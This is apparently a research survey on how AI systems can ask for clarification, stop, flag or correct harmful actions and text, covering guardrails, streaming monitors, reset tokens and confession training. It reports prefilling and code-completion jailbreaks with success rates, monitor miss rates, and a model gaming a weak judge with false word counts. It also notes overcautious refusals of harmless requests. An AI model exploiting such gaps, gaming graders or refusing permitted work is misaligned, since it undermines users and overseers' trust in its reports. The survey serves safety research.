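Developers commonly train chatbots to give the kinds of replies that human raters prefer when comparing possible replies to the same message. A clarifying question leaves the request unanswered, so a rater who doesn't see how the conversation continues may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why models rarely ask for clarification.

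Their remedy is to let the conversation continue before anyone rates it. Suppose ten people ask when the football season starts, and six mean association football while four mean the American game. An immediate answer about association football satisfies six of them and scores 0.6. If the model first asks which game they mean and then answers nine of the ten correctly, the question scores 0.9. A rater who saw only the first reply could not have given the question credit for those later answers.

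Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preferences of this kind, using a model to play the users. They tested the trained models on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. GPT-4 played the user in the test. It was given the answer that user expected, and it did not reply if the model's question missed the ambiguity. Training on these preferences raised F1 by 4–5% compared with ordinary preference training. In a version where the models could choose whether to ask, their choices were 3% more accurate than with existing methods.

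These labels reflect the benefit of a question but almost none of the effort of replying to it. They favor a question if it satisfies even one more user than an immediate answer would, and favor the immediate answer otherwise. A question that helped only one user in a hundred would therefore be labeled as the better choice, even though the other 99 would have replied to it for nothing. This is equivalent to setting *c* in the decision rule barely above zero.

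*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether assistants leave people in control, measured how often models ask for clarification without special training to do so. It gave 25 models 500 requests that each lacked a crucial fact. OpenAI's o3 model graded the replies and deducted points for faults, such as 4 out of 10 if the model's questions didn't address the most important missing information. The mean score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored under 10%. The newest models at the time (GPT-5 with and without extended thinking, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored between 62.2% and 81.4%.

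So the habit of answering at once had already weakened by the summer of 2025, when those four models came out. They are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The habit of asking can also be fragile. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Every request in this part of the test lacked something, so a model that asked a well-aimed question every time would get full marks. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against trying to maximise the score, since experienced users may know their request is vague and still want the best single answer.

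### CIGAsk: rewarding when to ask and what to ask

A model can ask at the right moment but still ask an unhelpful question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. One model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. A model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

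CIGAsk uses reinforcement learning on whole conversations, with GPT-4o playing a user who knows the intended meaning. The final answer earns up to 1 point for its overlap with the correct one. Two further rewards cover the asking. The first depends on whether the dataset marks the request as ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

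The difference in reward between asking and not asking is 0.6 for an ambiguous request and 0.3 for a clear one, so a missed question loses twice as much as a needless one. If the model thinks a request is ambiguous with probability *p*, asking earns 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) on average, and not asking earns −0.3*p*. Asking is better when *p* is above one third. The threshold would be one half if the model also earned 0.3 for staying silent on a clear request, so the asymmetry favors asking at lower probabilities of ambiguity.

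The second reward is for what the model asks. After the user replies, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, with the reply in the conversation and with it removed:

information gain = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply).

Suppose the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the right figure from 0.3 to 0.9. The gain is log 3, or about 1.10, and CIGAsk multiplies it by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.33. A reply that only repeats the request leaves the probability at 0.3 and gets no reward. This measure is close to the value of information, because a reply gets a reward only for making the right answer more likely.

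Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables:

| Method | Answer F1 | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that allows questions | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
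| CIGAsk without the information-gain reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the when-to-ask reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

With prompting alone, the model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning on example conversations that contained questions produced a model that never asked. Each of the two rewards had its intended effect. Without the when-to-ask reward, the model rarely asked and wasted about twice as large a share of its questions, often by making up the user's reply itself. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked fairly often, but its answers after a question were worse.

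CIGAsk still asks too much. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask a question on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Roughly three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. This is partly because the reward favours asking whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third. On two sets of ordinary trivia questions it had not trained on, CIGAsk asked only 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, and its answers were no worse than the original model's.

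The reward also penalizes every mistake equally, so a wrong dose would lose as many points as a wrong date, whereas a model following the decision rule would ask far sooner about the dose. A developer could give each training request its own penalty for error, but someone would have to set those penalties. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user always cooperates and answers accurately, and that the method needs requests that people have already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

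### Questions from agents

An agent can ask before it acts, or try something first and ask if that fails. Two methods from June 2026 take opposite approaches.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model (1.7 billion parameters) to ask questions on an agent's behalf. After each tool call, such as an order lookup, this model reads the result and either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward is the increase in the log-probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the goal's tokens. Staying silent earns zero, so a question that only adds clutter scores worse than no question. The simulated user reveals details only in reply to a specific question, because vague questions would earn a reward if the user volunteered details.

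The tasks were customer service requests to a shop and an airline, and the small model had trained only on the shop. It asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the success rate, averaged over five agents, from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. The gains are small in absolute terms. The 5.4-point rise on the airline's 50 tasks is fewer than three tasks per agent. But the weakest agents, at least, had little to gain. The Qwen3-8B agent's success rate rose from 15.4% to only 18.0% when Deng and colleagues gave it the user's full instructions from the start, and to 17.8% with the question-asking model.

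Deng and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions. When Li and colleagues tried that in CIGAsk instead of using a frozen copy, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that self-scoring hurt the agent method's results, but a frozen scorer would be worth trying with that method.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompts an agent, without any training, to give two scores at each step, one for how incomplete the request is (from 0 to 1) and one for its confidence in its next action. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask. A single confidence score can't distinguish an agent that should choose carefully because a shop has forty similar shirts from one that should ask because the user never mentioned a colour.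 The agent judges the request before it chooses an action, so it can ask before it has done anything.

Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in a shopping simulation and a household simulation, and ran five models on 100 tasks from each. Splitting the confidence score in two raised the F1 for asking by about 0.28 over a single score. The average F1 was still only 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for the household, while an agent that always asked would score 0.67 because half of the tasks lacked details. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about 10.5% of the incomplete requests. The additional instructions also seemed to distract the agents. Across all the benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with the full method. GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its actions was higher than its success rate in every test.

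Asking afterwards makes sense for harmless lookups, because a failed search does little harm and shows exactly what is missing. But asking afterwards doesn't help if the first call sends money to the wrong person. An agent that handles both kinds of action needs to ask before it acts, as in Matsnev's method, but his results suggest that it also needs training like that used by Deng and colleagues. Neither paper combines that timing with that training.

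### When the harm is an action

When a chatbot writes dangerous advice, the user may read each word as it appears, but when an agent takes a harmful action, the model first writes a command and software then runs it. The harm begins when the command runs, so an alarm raised on the finished command is still an early warning, provided that the software waits for it. Once the command has run, the harm may be impossible to undo.

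The simplest thing an agent can do is stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this on ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools so that no real money or patient record is at stake. The 144 scenarios include tasks with bank accounts, health records and smart locks. The user's request is always innocent but leaves something out. In one example, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but doesn't give enough detail for the agent to be sure who she is.

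The study tested 12 models with three prompts. The first was the usual prompt, the second also allowed the agent to quit, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely. An agent that quits explains why, so the user can supply the missing detail and start again. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Safety: usual prompt / must quit | Helpfulness: usual prompt / must quit | Tasks quit |
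|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 / 2.22 | 1.05 / 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 / 1.87 | 1.16 / 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 / 2.11 | 1.96 / 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.88 / 1.30 | 1.05 / 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | +0.40 | −0.03 | |

Permitting models to quit added only 0.17 to safety, much less than instructing them to. Bonagiri and colleagues call this a "compulsion to act". The tiny average loss of helpfulness is a little misleading, though, because the six proprietary models, which did most of the quitting, lost about 0.10 each, while the six open entries mostly carried on as before and gained about 0.04.

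Claude Sonnet 4 quit nearly three quarters of the tasks and lost almost no helpfulness, because it had already been doing those tasks badly. But ToolEmu contains only scenarios that its designers chose for their risks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work. A rule to quit whenever bad consequences are possible would stop most useful actions if followed literally. These agents were told to quit by a prompt and had no training in it. A prompt is easy to add and works immediately on models that follow it, but it did almost nothing for the Llama models, which would need training.

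Quitting gives up the whole task, while a confirmation request takes only a little of the user's time. Suppose a bank transfer is worth 4 to the user, a mistake in it loses the user 50, and confirming takes time worth 1. With a 10% risk of a mistake, going ahead is worth 4 − 5 = −1 on average, and quitting is worth 0. If the user checks the details and corrects four mistakes in five, the risk falls to 2% and confirming is worth 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the agent should confirm. When the initial risk is below 2.5%, the time spent confirming is worth more than the expected loss it prevents, and the agent should make the transfer without asking.

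If the user approves everything out of habit, the risk stays at 10% and confirming is worth −2, which is worse than quitting. An agent should therefore save confirmation for actions that are risky or hard to undo, as OpenAI's Model Spec recommends, and show the user the details that matter. For example, it could ask "Send £900 to the account ending 4471, which you have never paid before?" instead of "Shall I continue?", so that the user has something to check.

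### Checking a command before it runs

An agent that doesn't detect a danger won't quit or ask for confirmation. A separate guardrail can check each command before it runs, but like the agent, it has to assess the command without seeing the result.

AgentDoG-Step is a family of such guardrails, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to *AgentDoG2* (2026), each training example contains the history of the task and the proposed action but not its outcome. To make the examples, a model plans a task in which a particular step will be the first unsafe one. It then writes several versions that are identical up to that step. In one the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it finishes the legitimate task some other way. A separate harmless task uses the same tools. The guardrail therefore has to judge the action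 itself rather than react to a suspicious history or a powerful tool. Training the guardrail to name the source of the risk even when the action was safe reduced its mistakes on safe actions.

DreamGuard, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), looks further ahead. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. DreamGuard keeps a compact running summary of the task, predicts how the proposed action would change it, and computes two scores from the prediction. One is the danger of the action itself. The other is the danger that the task is heading for harm, for which the training target is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, and shrinks with each earlier step. The guardrail then chooses one of three responses:

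- *Block* if the proposed action itself scores above a strict threshold.
- *Hold* if the combined evidence, including recent steps, is above a second threshold. The software stops and takes some cautious measure, which could be a confirmation request.
- *Pass* otherwise.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from the highest scores in safe tasks, much as PREWARN does.

The table gives error rates for both guardrails. Those for the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG-Step model are calculated from its published accuracy, F1 and worst-class recall, which is the lower of its success rates on safe and unsafe actions.

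| Guardrail and test | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG-Step, per action* | | |
| TS-Bench-Dojo | about 3% | about 4% |
| TS-Bench-ASB | 12% | about 10% |
| StepShield | 2% | about 1% |
| *DreamGuard, per task* | | |
| SafetyDrift | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 25.8% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 22.8% | 9.8% |

The two halves of the table aren't comparable, because a guardrail that checks every action has many chances to interrupt a task. On StepShield, AgentDoG-Step wrongly stops about 1.2% of safe actions. Tasks in the same laboratory's benchmark of long tasks average 49 actions. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe task of that length would be 1 − 0.988⁴⁹, or about 45%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably lower, but a developer should still set the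 threshold using whole tasks, as Lin and colleagues did.

DreamGuard's best result is on SafetyDrift, which also supplied its training data and thresholds. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 27 unsafe and 27 safe tasks, in which DreamGuard would have missed one unsafe task and wrongly stopped one safe task. On the other three benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it missed about a quarter of the unsafe tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating it with data from each new setting. The reported miss rates may be slightly too low, because an alarm anywhere in an unsafe task counts as a catch, even after the harmful step.

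On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard stepped in before the harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe tasks, by an average of 3.6 steps. On ASSE-Security, where the harm usually comes from a single action with little build-up, it did so in 34.8%. Failing to step in early matters less here than it would for text, because blocking the harmful command itself still prevents the harm. The forward-looking score seems to help. Without it, the share of early interventions on ASSE-Security fell to 25.8%, and false alarms rose from 9.8% to 24.9%.

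In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, so an operator could run it on every command and have a slower check or a person review the commands it holds.

### Asking for help before an irreversible error

The trained models and guardrails described so far learned from examples of harm or confusion. In a new setting, an agent may have no examples, and it can't safely gather them by trial and error. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, yet most theory about machine learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake.

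Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can consult a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent aims to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They proved that without further assumptions an agent must either keep asking the mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

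Suppose an agent faces two buttons it has never seen. One leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever, and the agent can only tell them apart by pressing one. It can't work out which to press by reasoning, but it could find out with a single question to someone who knows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. The agent follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks when a situation is unlike anything it has met. Regret is the total reward the mentor would be expected to earn from the same starting point minus the agent's. Over *T* steps, both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than *T*, so the average of each per step approaches zero.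 If the number of questions grew like the square root of *T*, for instance, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- A mentor is always available, and shows the agent what to do before it acts.
- The mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of strategies that an agent could learn if mistakes did no lasting harm.
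- The agent can measure how similar two situations are, and what it learned in one carries over to the other, less reliably the more they differ. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it offers no protection if the mentor makes fatal mistakes. It also weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the bound on regret over *T* steps grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving constants aside, after a million steps the bound on average regret per step falls to about 3% of its initial value for *n* = 1, but only to about 53% for *n* = 10. A language model's internal state contains thousands of numbers, so the bound would barely shrink over any realistic period unless far fewer numbers can describe what matters.

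The decision rule relies on the model's estimate of its own error, which is least reliable when the model is confidently wrong. The theory offers a different reason to ask, unfamiliarity, which could trigger a question even then. But that depends on how the agent measures similarity. The son's question resembles hundreds of harmless ones about sleeping badly and differs mainly in mentioning a prescribed sedative. If the agent measures that as a small difference, local generalization fails and the agent doesn't ask.

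## What can be done once the harmful text has started or finished?

If the model neither asks the son a question nor raises a flag, it writes that his mother can take two tablets with her usual sedative. It can still stop partway and correct itself, and the operator's software can cut the answer short or discard it. If the son has already read the whole answer, a report afterwards can at least let someone contact him.

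### Safety training that reaches only a few tokens

Chatbots rarely stop partway through a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, which had no safety training, token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions was large for the first few tokens and small after that, so safety training had mainly changed how a response begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests. Such an opening makes harmful answers much less likely even without safety training. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its response with "I apologize, but I cannot".

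The probability of a harmful response is a product:

P(harmful response) = P(first token) × P(the rest | first token).

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making only its first token less likely. If that token has a probability of 0.001 and the rest would follow it 90% of the time, the full answer has a probability of 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But if the token does appear, by chance or because an attacker put it there, the rest still follows 90% of the time. When the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to 42.1%. With 40 tokens, it was 57.0%.

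Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, because nobody naturally starts a harmful answer and then refuses to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the model soon opens every response to a harmful request with a refusal, so it is rarely graded on what it does after a harmful opening.

Their remedy is to train on *recovery examples*. They paired 256 harmful requests with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. The other half, the program put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in front of it. For the fake bank letter, an example might read "Dear Mrs Ellis, I am writing from your bank's I can't help with this." The loss is

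*L* = 0.2 · [ −log P(refusal | request, first *k* harmful tokens) ] + 0.8 · [ −log P(original answer | harmless request) ].

The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The second term helps preserve its ordinary answers. After training, the rate of harmful responses fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 supplied tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. But this test closely resembles the training. Against attacks that search for an effective wording of the request, the success rate fell by only about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model also became slightly less useful, beating a reference model in 49.5% of comparisons instead of 51.8%.

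Newer work examines which harmful openings a model should practise on. *Self-ReSET* (2026) cites evidence that fixed recovery examples are less effective than reinforcement learning because they differ from the reasoning the model itself writes. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) cuts the harmful text at the point where the model is most likely to continue harmfully, rather than at a random point. Such changes may extend the effect of training further into the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between tokens 20 and 100.

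### Refusing at any position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found the same habit by counting refusals. Over 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 478 times within the first five tokens and twice after that. Their training method uses recovery examples and adds a second term:

*L* = −log P(refusal | request, first *k* harmful tokens) − Σ log P("sorry" | request, harmful answer up to token *t*),

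where the sum runs over every position *t* in the harmful answer. A recovery example contains one switch from harm to refusal. The second term asks for "sorry" after every token, so a 300-token answer provides 300 such switches.

The table shows how often attacks on Llama-3-70B succeeded. In the last column, the harmful request emerges only while the model is completing code.

| Training | Average of six attacks | Code-completion attack |
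|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal examples | 70.6% | 86.0% |
| With recovery examples | 47.3% | 88.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| With both | 8.8% | 21.5% |

The second term was meant to teach late refusals, but it also trains early warning. It trains the model to say "sorry" even after the harmless opening of a harmful answer, which amounts to giving every earlier token the answer's final label. Yuan and colleagues also recounted the attacks, this time counting a response as a failure if it contained any harmful step before the refusal. The average failure rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so when the model refused, it almost always did so before giving a harmful step. Yet about half of its refusals came after the response had started. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to stop partway through an answer, before it gives a harmful step.

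The drawback was that the model refused 64.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training. Adding 200 borderline examples reduced this to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. Those examples came from XSTest, so the improvement would probably be smaller on other harmless requests.

### Discarding a bad start

If a model refuses partway through a harmful answer, the user can still see what it has already written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a reset token instead and then write a new answer. The software removes everything up to and including the token from the output. The removed text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

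To make the training examples, they cut unsafe responses at random points until a guardrail, Llama Guard 2, judged the opening unsafe. The fine-tuning loss is

*L* = −log P(reset token, safe answer | request, unsafe opening) − log P(safe answer | request).

The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. In one kind of pair, an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer is preferred to the full unsafe answer. In the other, a safe answer is preferred to a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe answer, which discourages needless resets.

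On 1,033 harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell from 5.2% with ordinary preference training to 1.5% with resets. For Gemma-2-2B it fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Fine-tuning alone achieved little, because Llama then reset only 0.2% of its responses, compared with 49.9% after the preference stage. Most of those later resets were probably unnecessary, since Llama gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of the requests without them. On ordinary requests the model almost never reset.

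On the harmful requests, the resets delayed the first useful word by an average of one second and cut the output of useful text by about 12%. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's score before the softmax removed most of the delay and lost output, and left the model about as safe.

However, deleting text protects users only if they haven't read it yet. The reset training also taught the model to reset once a guardrail could already recognise the harm, whereas red flag training puts its token anywhere in a harmful response. Zhang and colleagues expect resets to work less well for factual errors, which are harder to recognise than unsafe text.

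Starting again is wasteful when only one sentence of a long answer is bad. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) has the model rewrite just the faulty part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has it output one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. In the sedative answer, this could remove the two dangerous sentences and keep the advice about bedtime and coffee. The training examples need care, since the same study found that a model trained on the earlier method's data did much worse than a standard one on the LMSYS benchmark.

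### Cutting the answer off

A separate monitor can stop an answer without changing the model. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) presents one that scores each token as the model writes it and ends the response at the *k*th token it judges harmful. A larger *k* means fewer false alarms but more missed harmful responses.

They had a language model mark the harmful sentences in some 29,000 responses, and then labelled every noun, verb and other content word in those sentences as harmful. Besides learning these labels, the monitor learns to judge the whole response, and a third loss term ties the two together:

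−log(1 − *h* + *h* · *m*),

where *h* is the probability that the whole response is harmful and *m* is the highest token score. If *h* is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.2, the loss is 1.27. It drops to 0.20 if one token reaches 0.8. A response can therefore not count as harmful while all its tokens pass as safe.

The 1.5-billion-parameter monitor read only part of each harmful response but reached an F1 of 97.9%, almost equal to the 98.2% of a same-sized detector that read every response to the end. The largest monitor, with 7 billion parameters, stopped harmful responses 18% of the way through on average. Running a whole-response detector on unfinished text worked much worse. Used this way, the 7-billion-parameter detector stopped about 37% of harmless responses.

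The 18% figure measures how much of the response the monitor read, not how close the alarm was to the onset of harm. If the monitor stops a 500-token response at token 90, it has read 18% of the response. That alarm is 60 tokens early if the harm would have started at token 150, but 80 tokens late if the harm started at token 10.

In the dataset, a lot of harm seems to come before that point. Harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the responses, and an average harmful response contains about 135 of them. Cutting every harmful response off 18% of the way through would therefore still let through an average of about 25 harmful words.

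*NExT-Guard* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Its annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses where the harm was easy to locate. Both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor by Li, Sheng and colleagues tended to stop before that token. The two results are compatible because *NExT-Guard* labels only explicit content, which starts later than the first content word of a harmful sentence, where the other study's labels begin. *NExT-Guard* treats the early stops as mistakes caused by suspicious keywords, but some of them may be successes for an operator who wants early warning. Rollouts from the stopping points would show how often harmful text would have followed.

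### Switching on a safer adapter

Ending the response also deprives the user of anything good that would have followed. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses an internal alarm to change how the model continues, in models that read images as well as text. At each token, a linear probe on the model's last layer estimates whether the next step will be unsafe. A score above 0.8 switches on a LoRA adapter trained to steer the response back to safety. The adapter stays on for eight tokens, and each new alarm restarts the count.

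In the probe's training data, only the point just before the first clearly risky token was labeled positive. The adapter learned to continue from there with a sentence such as "I should stop here" and then a safe answer. The computation that produces the alarm also produces the next token's probabilities, so the adapter can only affect the token after that. Putting the label earlier would allow for this delay but interrupt more harmless answers.

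The table gives average scores for Qwen3.5-9B on five safety benchmarks and three tests of general ability.

| Version | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.6 | 67.9 |
| Adapter switched on by the alarm | 88.9 | 67.6 |
| Adapter always on | 89.4 | 60.4 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 88.9 | 45.0 |

The alarm preserves most of the adapter's safety gain and nearly all of the model's ability. But the gain is small, and on three other models it was only 0.7 to 1.2 points. Oddly, keeping the adapter on for 12 tokens instead of 8 brought safety back to the original level, which suggests that differences of two points may be partly noise.

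Ma and colleagues also checked whether the probe was reacting only to the request. They paired safe and unsafe openings to the same requests, and the probe caught 92% of the unsafe ones, with 88.5% of its alarms correct, so it does track the answer. But the unsafe openings already showed a willingness to comply, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work on an answer that starts well and turns harmful later.

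### Confessions

Even without an earlier warning, the model can report on its answer afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, a confession, when instructed to in a system message. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.

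Training rewards the answer for the usual qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness, while a separate reward model grades the confession on honesty alone. Admitting to a violation doesn't lower the answer's reward, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and get more by confessing.

In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and a weak judge accepted this. In its confession, the model then stated that the answer had not met the requirement. OpenAI deliberately used the weak judge to train both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model exploited the judge more often in its answers, but it confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

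Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by the effort that honesty takes. On a hard programming task, cheating may have a 50% chance of earning the reward and an honest solution 10%, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, denying the cheating may also work half the time, but it is easy for the model to point to the line where it cheated and for the judge to check it. If an honest confession convinces the judge 90% of the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying. The argument is weaker for subtle faults, because a judge that can't find the fault can't tell a false denial from a true one.

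Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it failed to report depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about one in eleven if it broke them in half of its responses, and nearly half if it broke them in a tenth.

Most missed violations came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. So a confession probably wouldn't help with the sleeping tablets if the model believes the two drugs are safe together. Barak and colleagues add that confessions may not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. In a newer training run, confessions got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why.

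Training a model to confess might also change its ordinary answers, since both use the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter that is off while the main model writes.

### When waiting does no harm

| Remedy | What the user may have seen | Delay | Evidence available | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Harmless text only | None, unless the flag leads to a check | The request and a harmless opening | False alarms |
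| Refusal midway | Everything before the refusal | None | The text so far | Needless refusals |
| Reset token | The deleted text, if it was on screen | About a second on harmful requests | The text so far | Wasted text |
| Streaming monitor | Everything before the stop | About one token | The text so far | A second model running throughout |
| Safer adapter | Everything before the switch | None | The text so far and the model's state | Precise labels for training |
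| Check before release | Nothing harmful, if the check works | The time to write the whole answer | The whole text | Every user waits |
| Confession after release | Everything | None | The whole text and the model's own reasoning | Someone has to act on the report |

Waiting can give a checker better evidence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes software that takes an unfinished response, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and reads the model's state there. A linear probe could tell harmful text from harmless text more accurately the further the response had gone. The extra text may add little for openly harmful answers, since the monitor by Li, Sheng and colleagues did almost as well without it. It matters more in the sleeping tablets example. Before the answer, a checker would have to guess what the model might recommend, but afterwards it can look up the two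 drugs in a database of interactions, without relying on the model to detect the danger of combining them.

The wait can also be much shorter than a whole answer. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the total time when a guardrail checks each sentence. If a response has *N* tokens in *M* sentences, the model writes *v* tokens per second and each check takes *D* seconds, then

- checking once at the end takes *N*/*v* + *D*,
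- pausing the model for every check takes *N*/*v* + *MD*,
- checking each sentence while the model writes the next takes *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1)Δ + *D*, where Δ is the time by which a check outlasts the writing of a sentence, or zero if it doesn't.

The average response in its tests had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens per second, the three methods would take 3.24, 3.78 and 3.24 seconds. The first method checks at the end, so the user sees nothing for 3.24 seconds. The last method takes the same total time but can show the first sentence after about 0.24 seconds.

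An alarm raised at the end of the first unsafe sentence still comes in time with such a buffer, because the user hasn't seen that sentence. Without a buffer, how much the user sees depends on the guardrail's speed. According to Kavumba and colleagues, if the guardrail runs faster than the model writes a token, the next token never reaches the user, and if it takes up to twice as long, roughly one more token does. A one-sentence buffer doesn't help when sentences are harmful only in combination, as when a dose appears in one and "every night" in the next.

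Waiting for the whole text does little harm when nobody is reading along, as with a draft email, an overnight report or a program that a colleague will review before running it. The same is true of a hidden chain of thought. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor to insert "Wait, think safely" when the reasoning turns unsafe. Inserting it in the first one to three steps was usually enough to make the rest safe. In a live chat, users can tolerate a delay of one sentence but perhaps not of a page. A voice assistant can't take back a sentence it has spoken, and someone asking for first aid shouldn't have to wait for the full answer.

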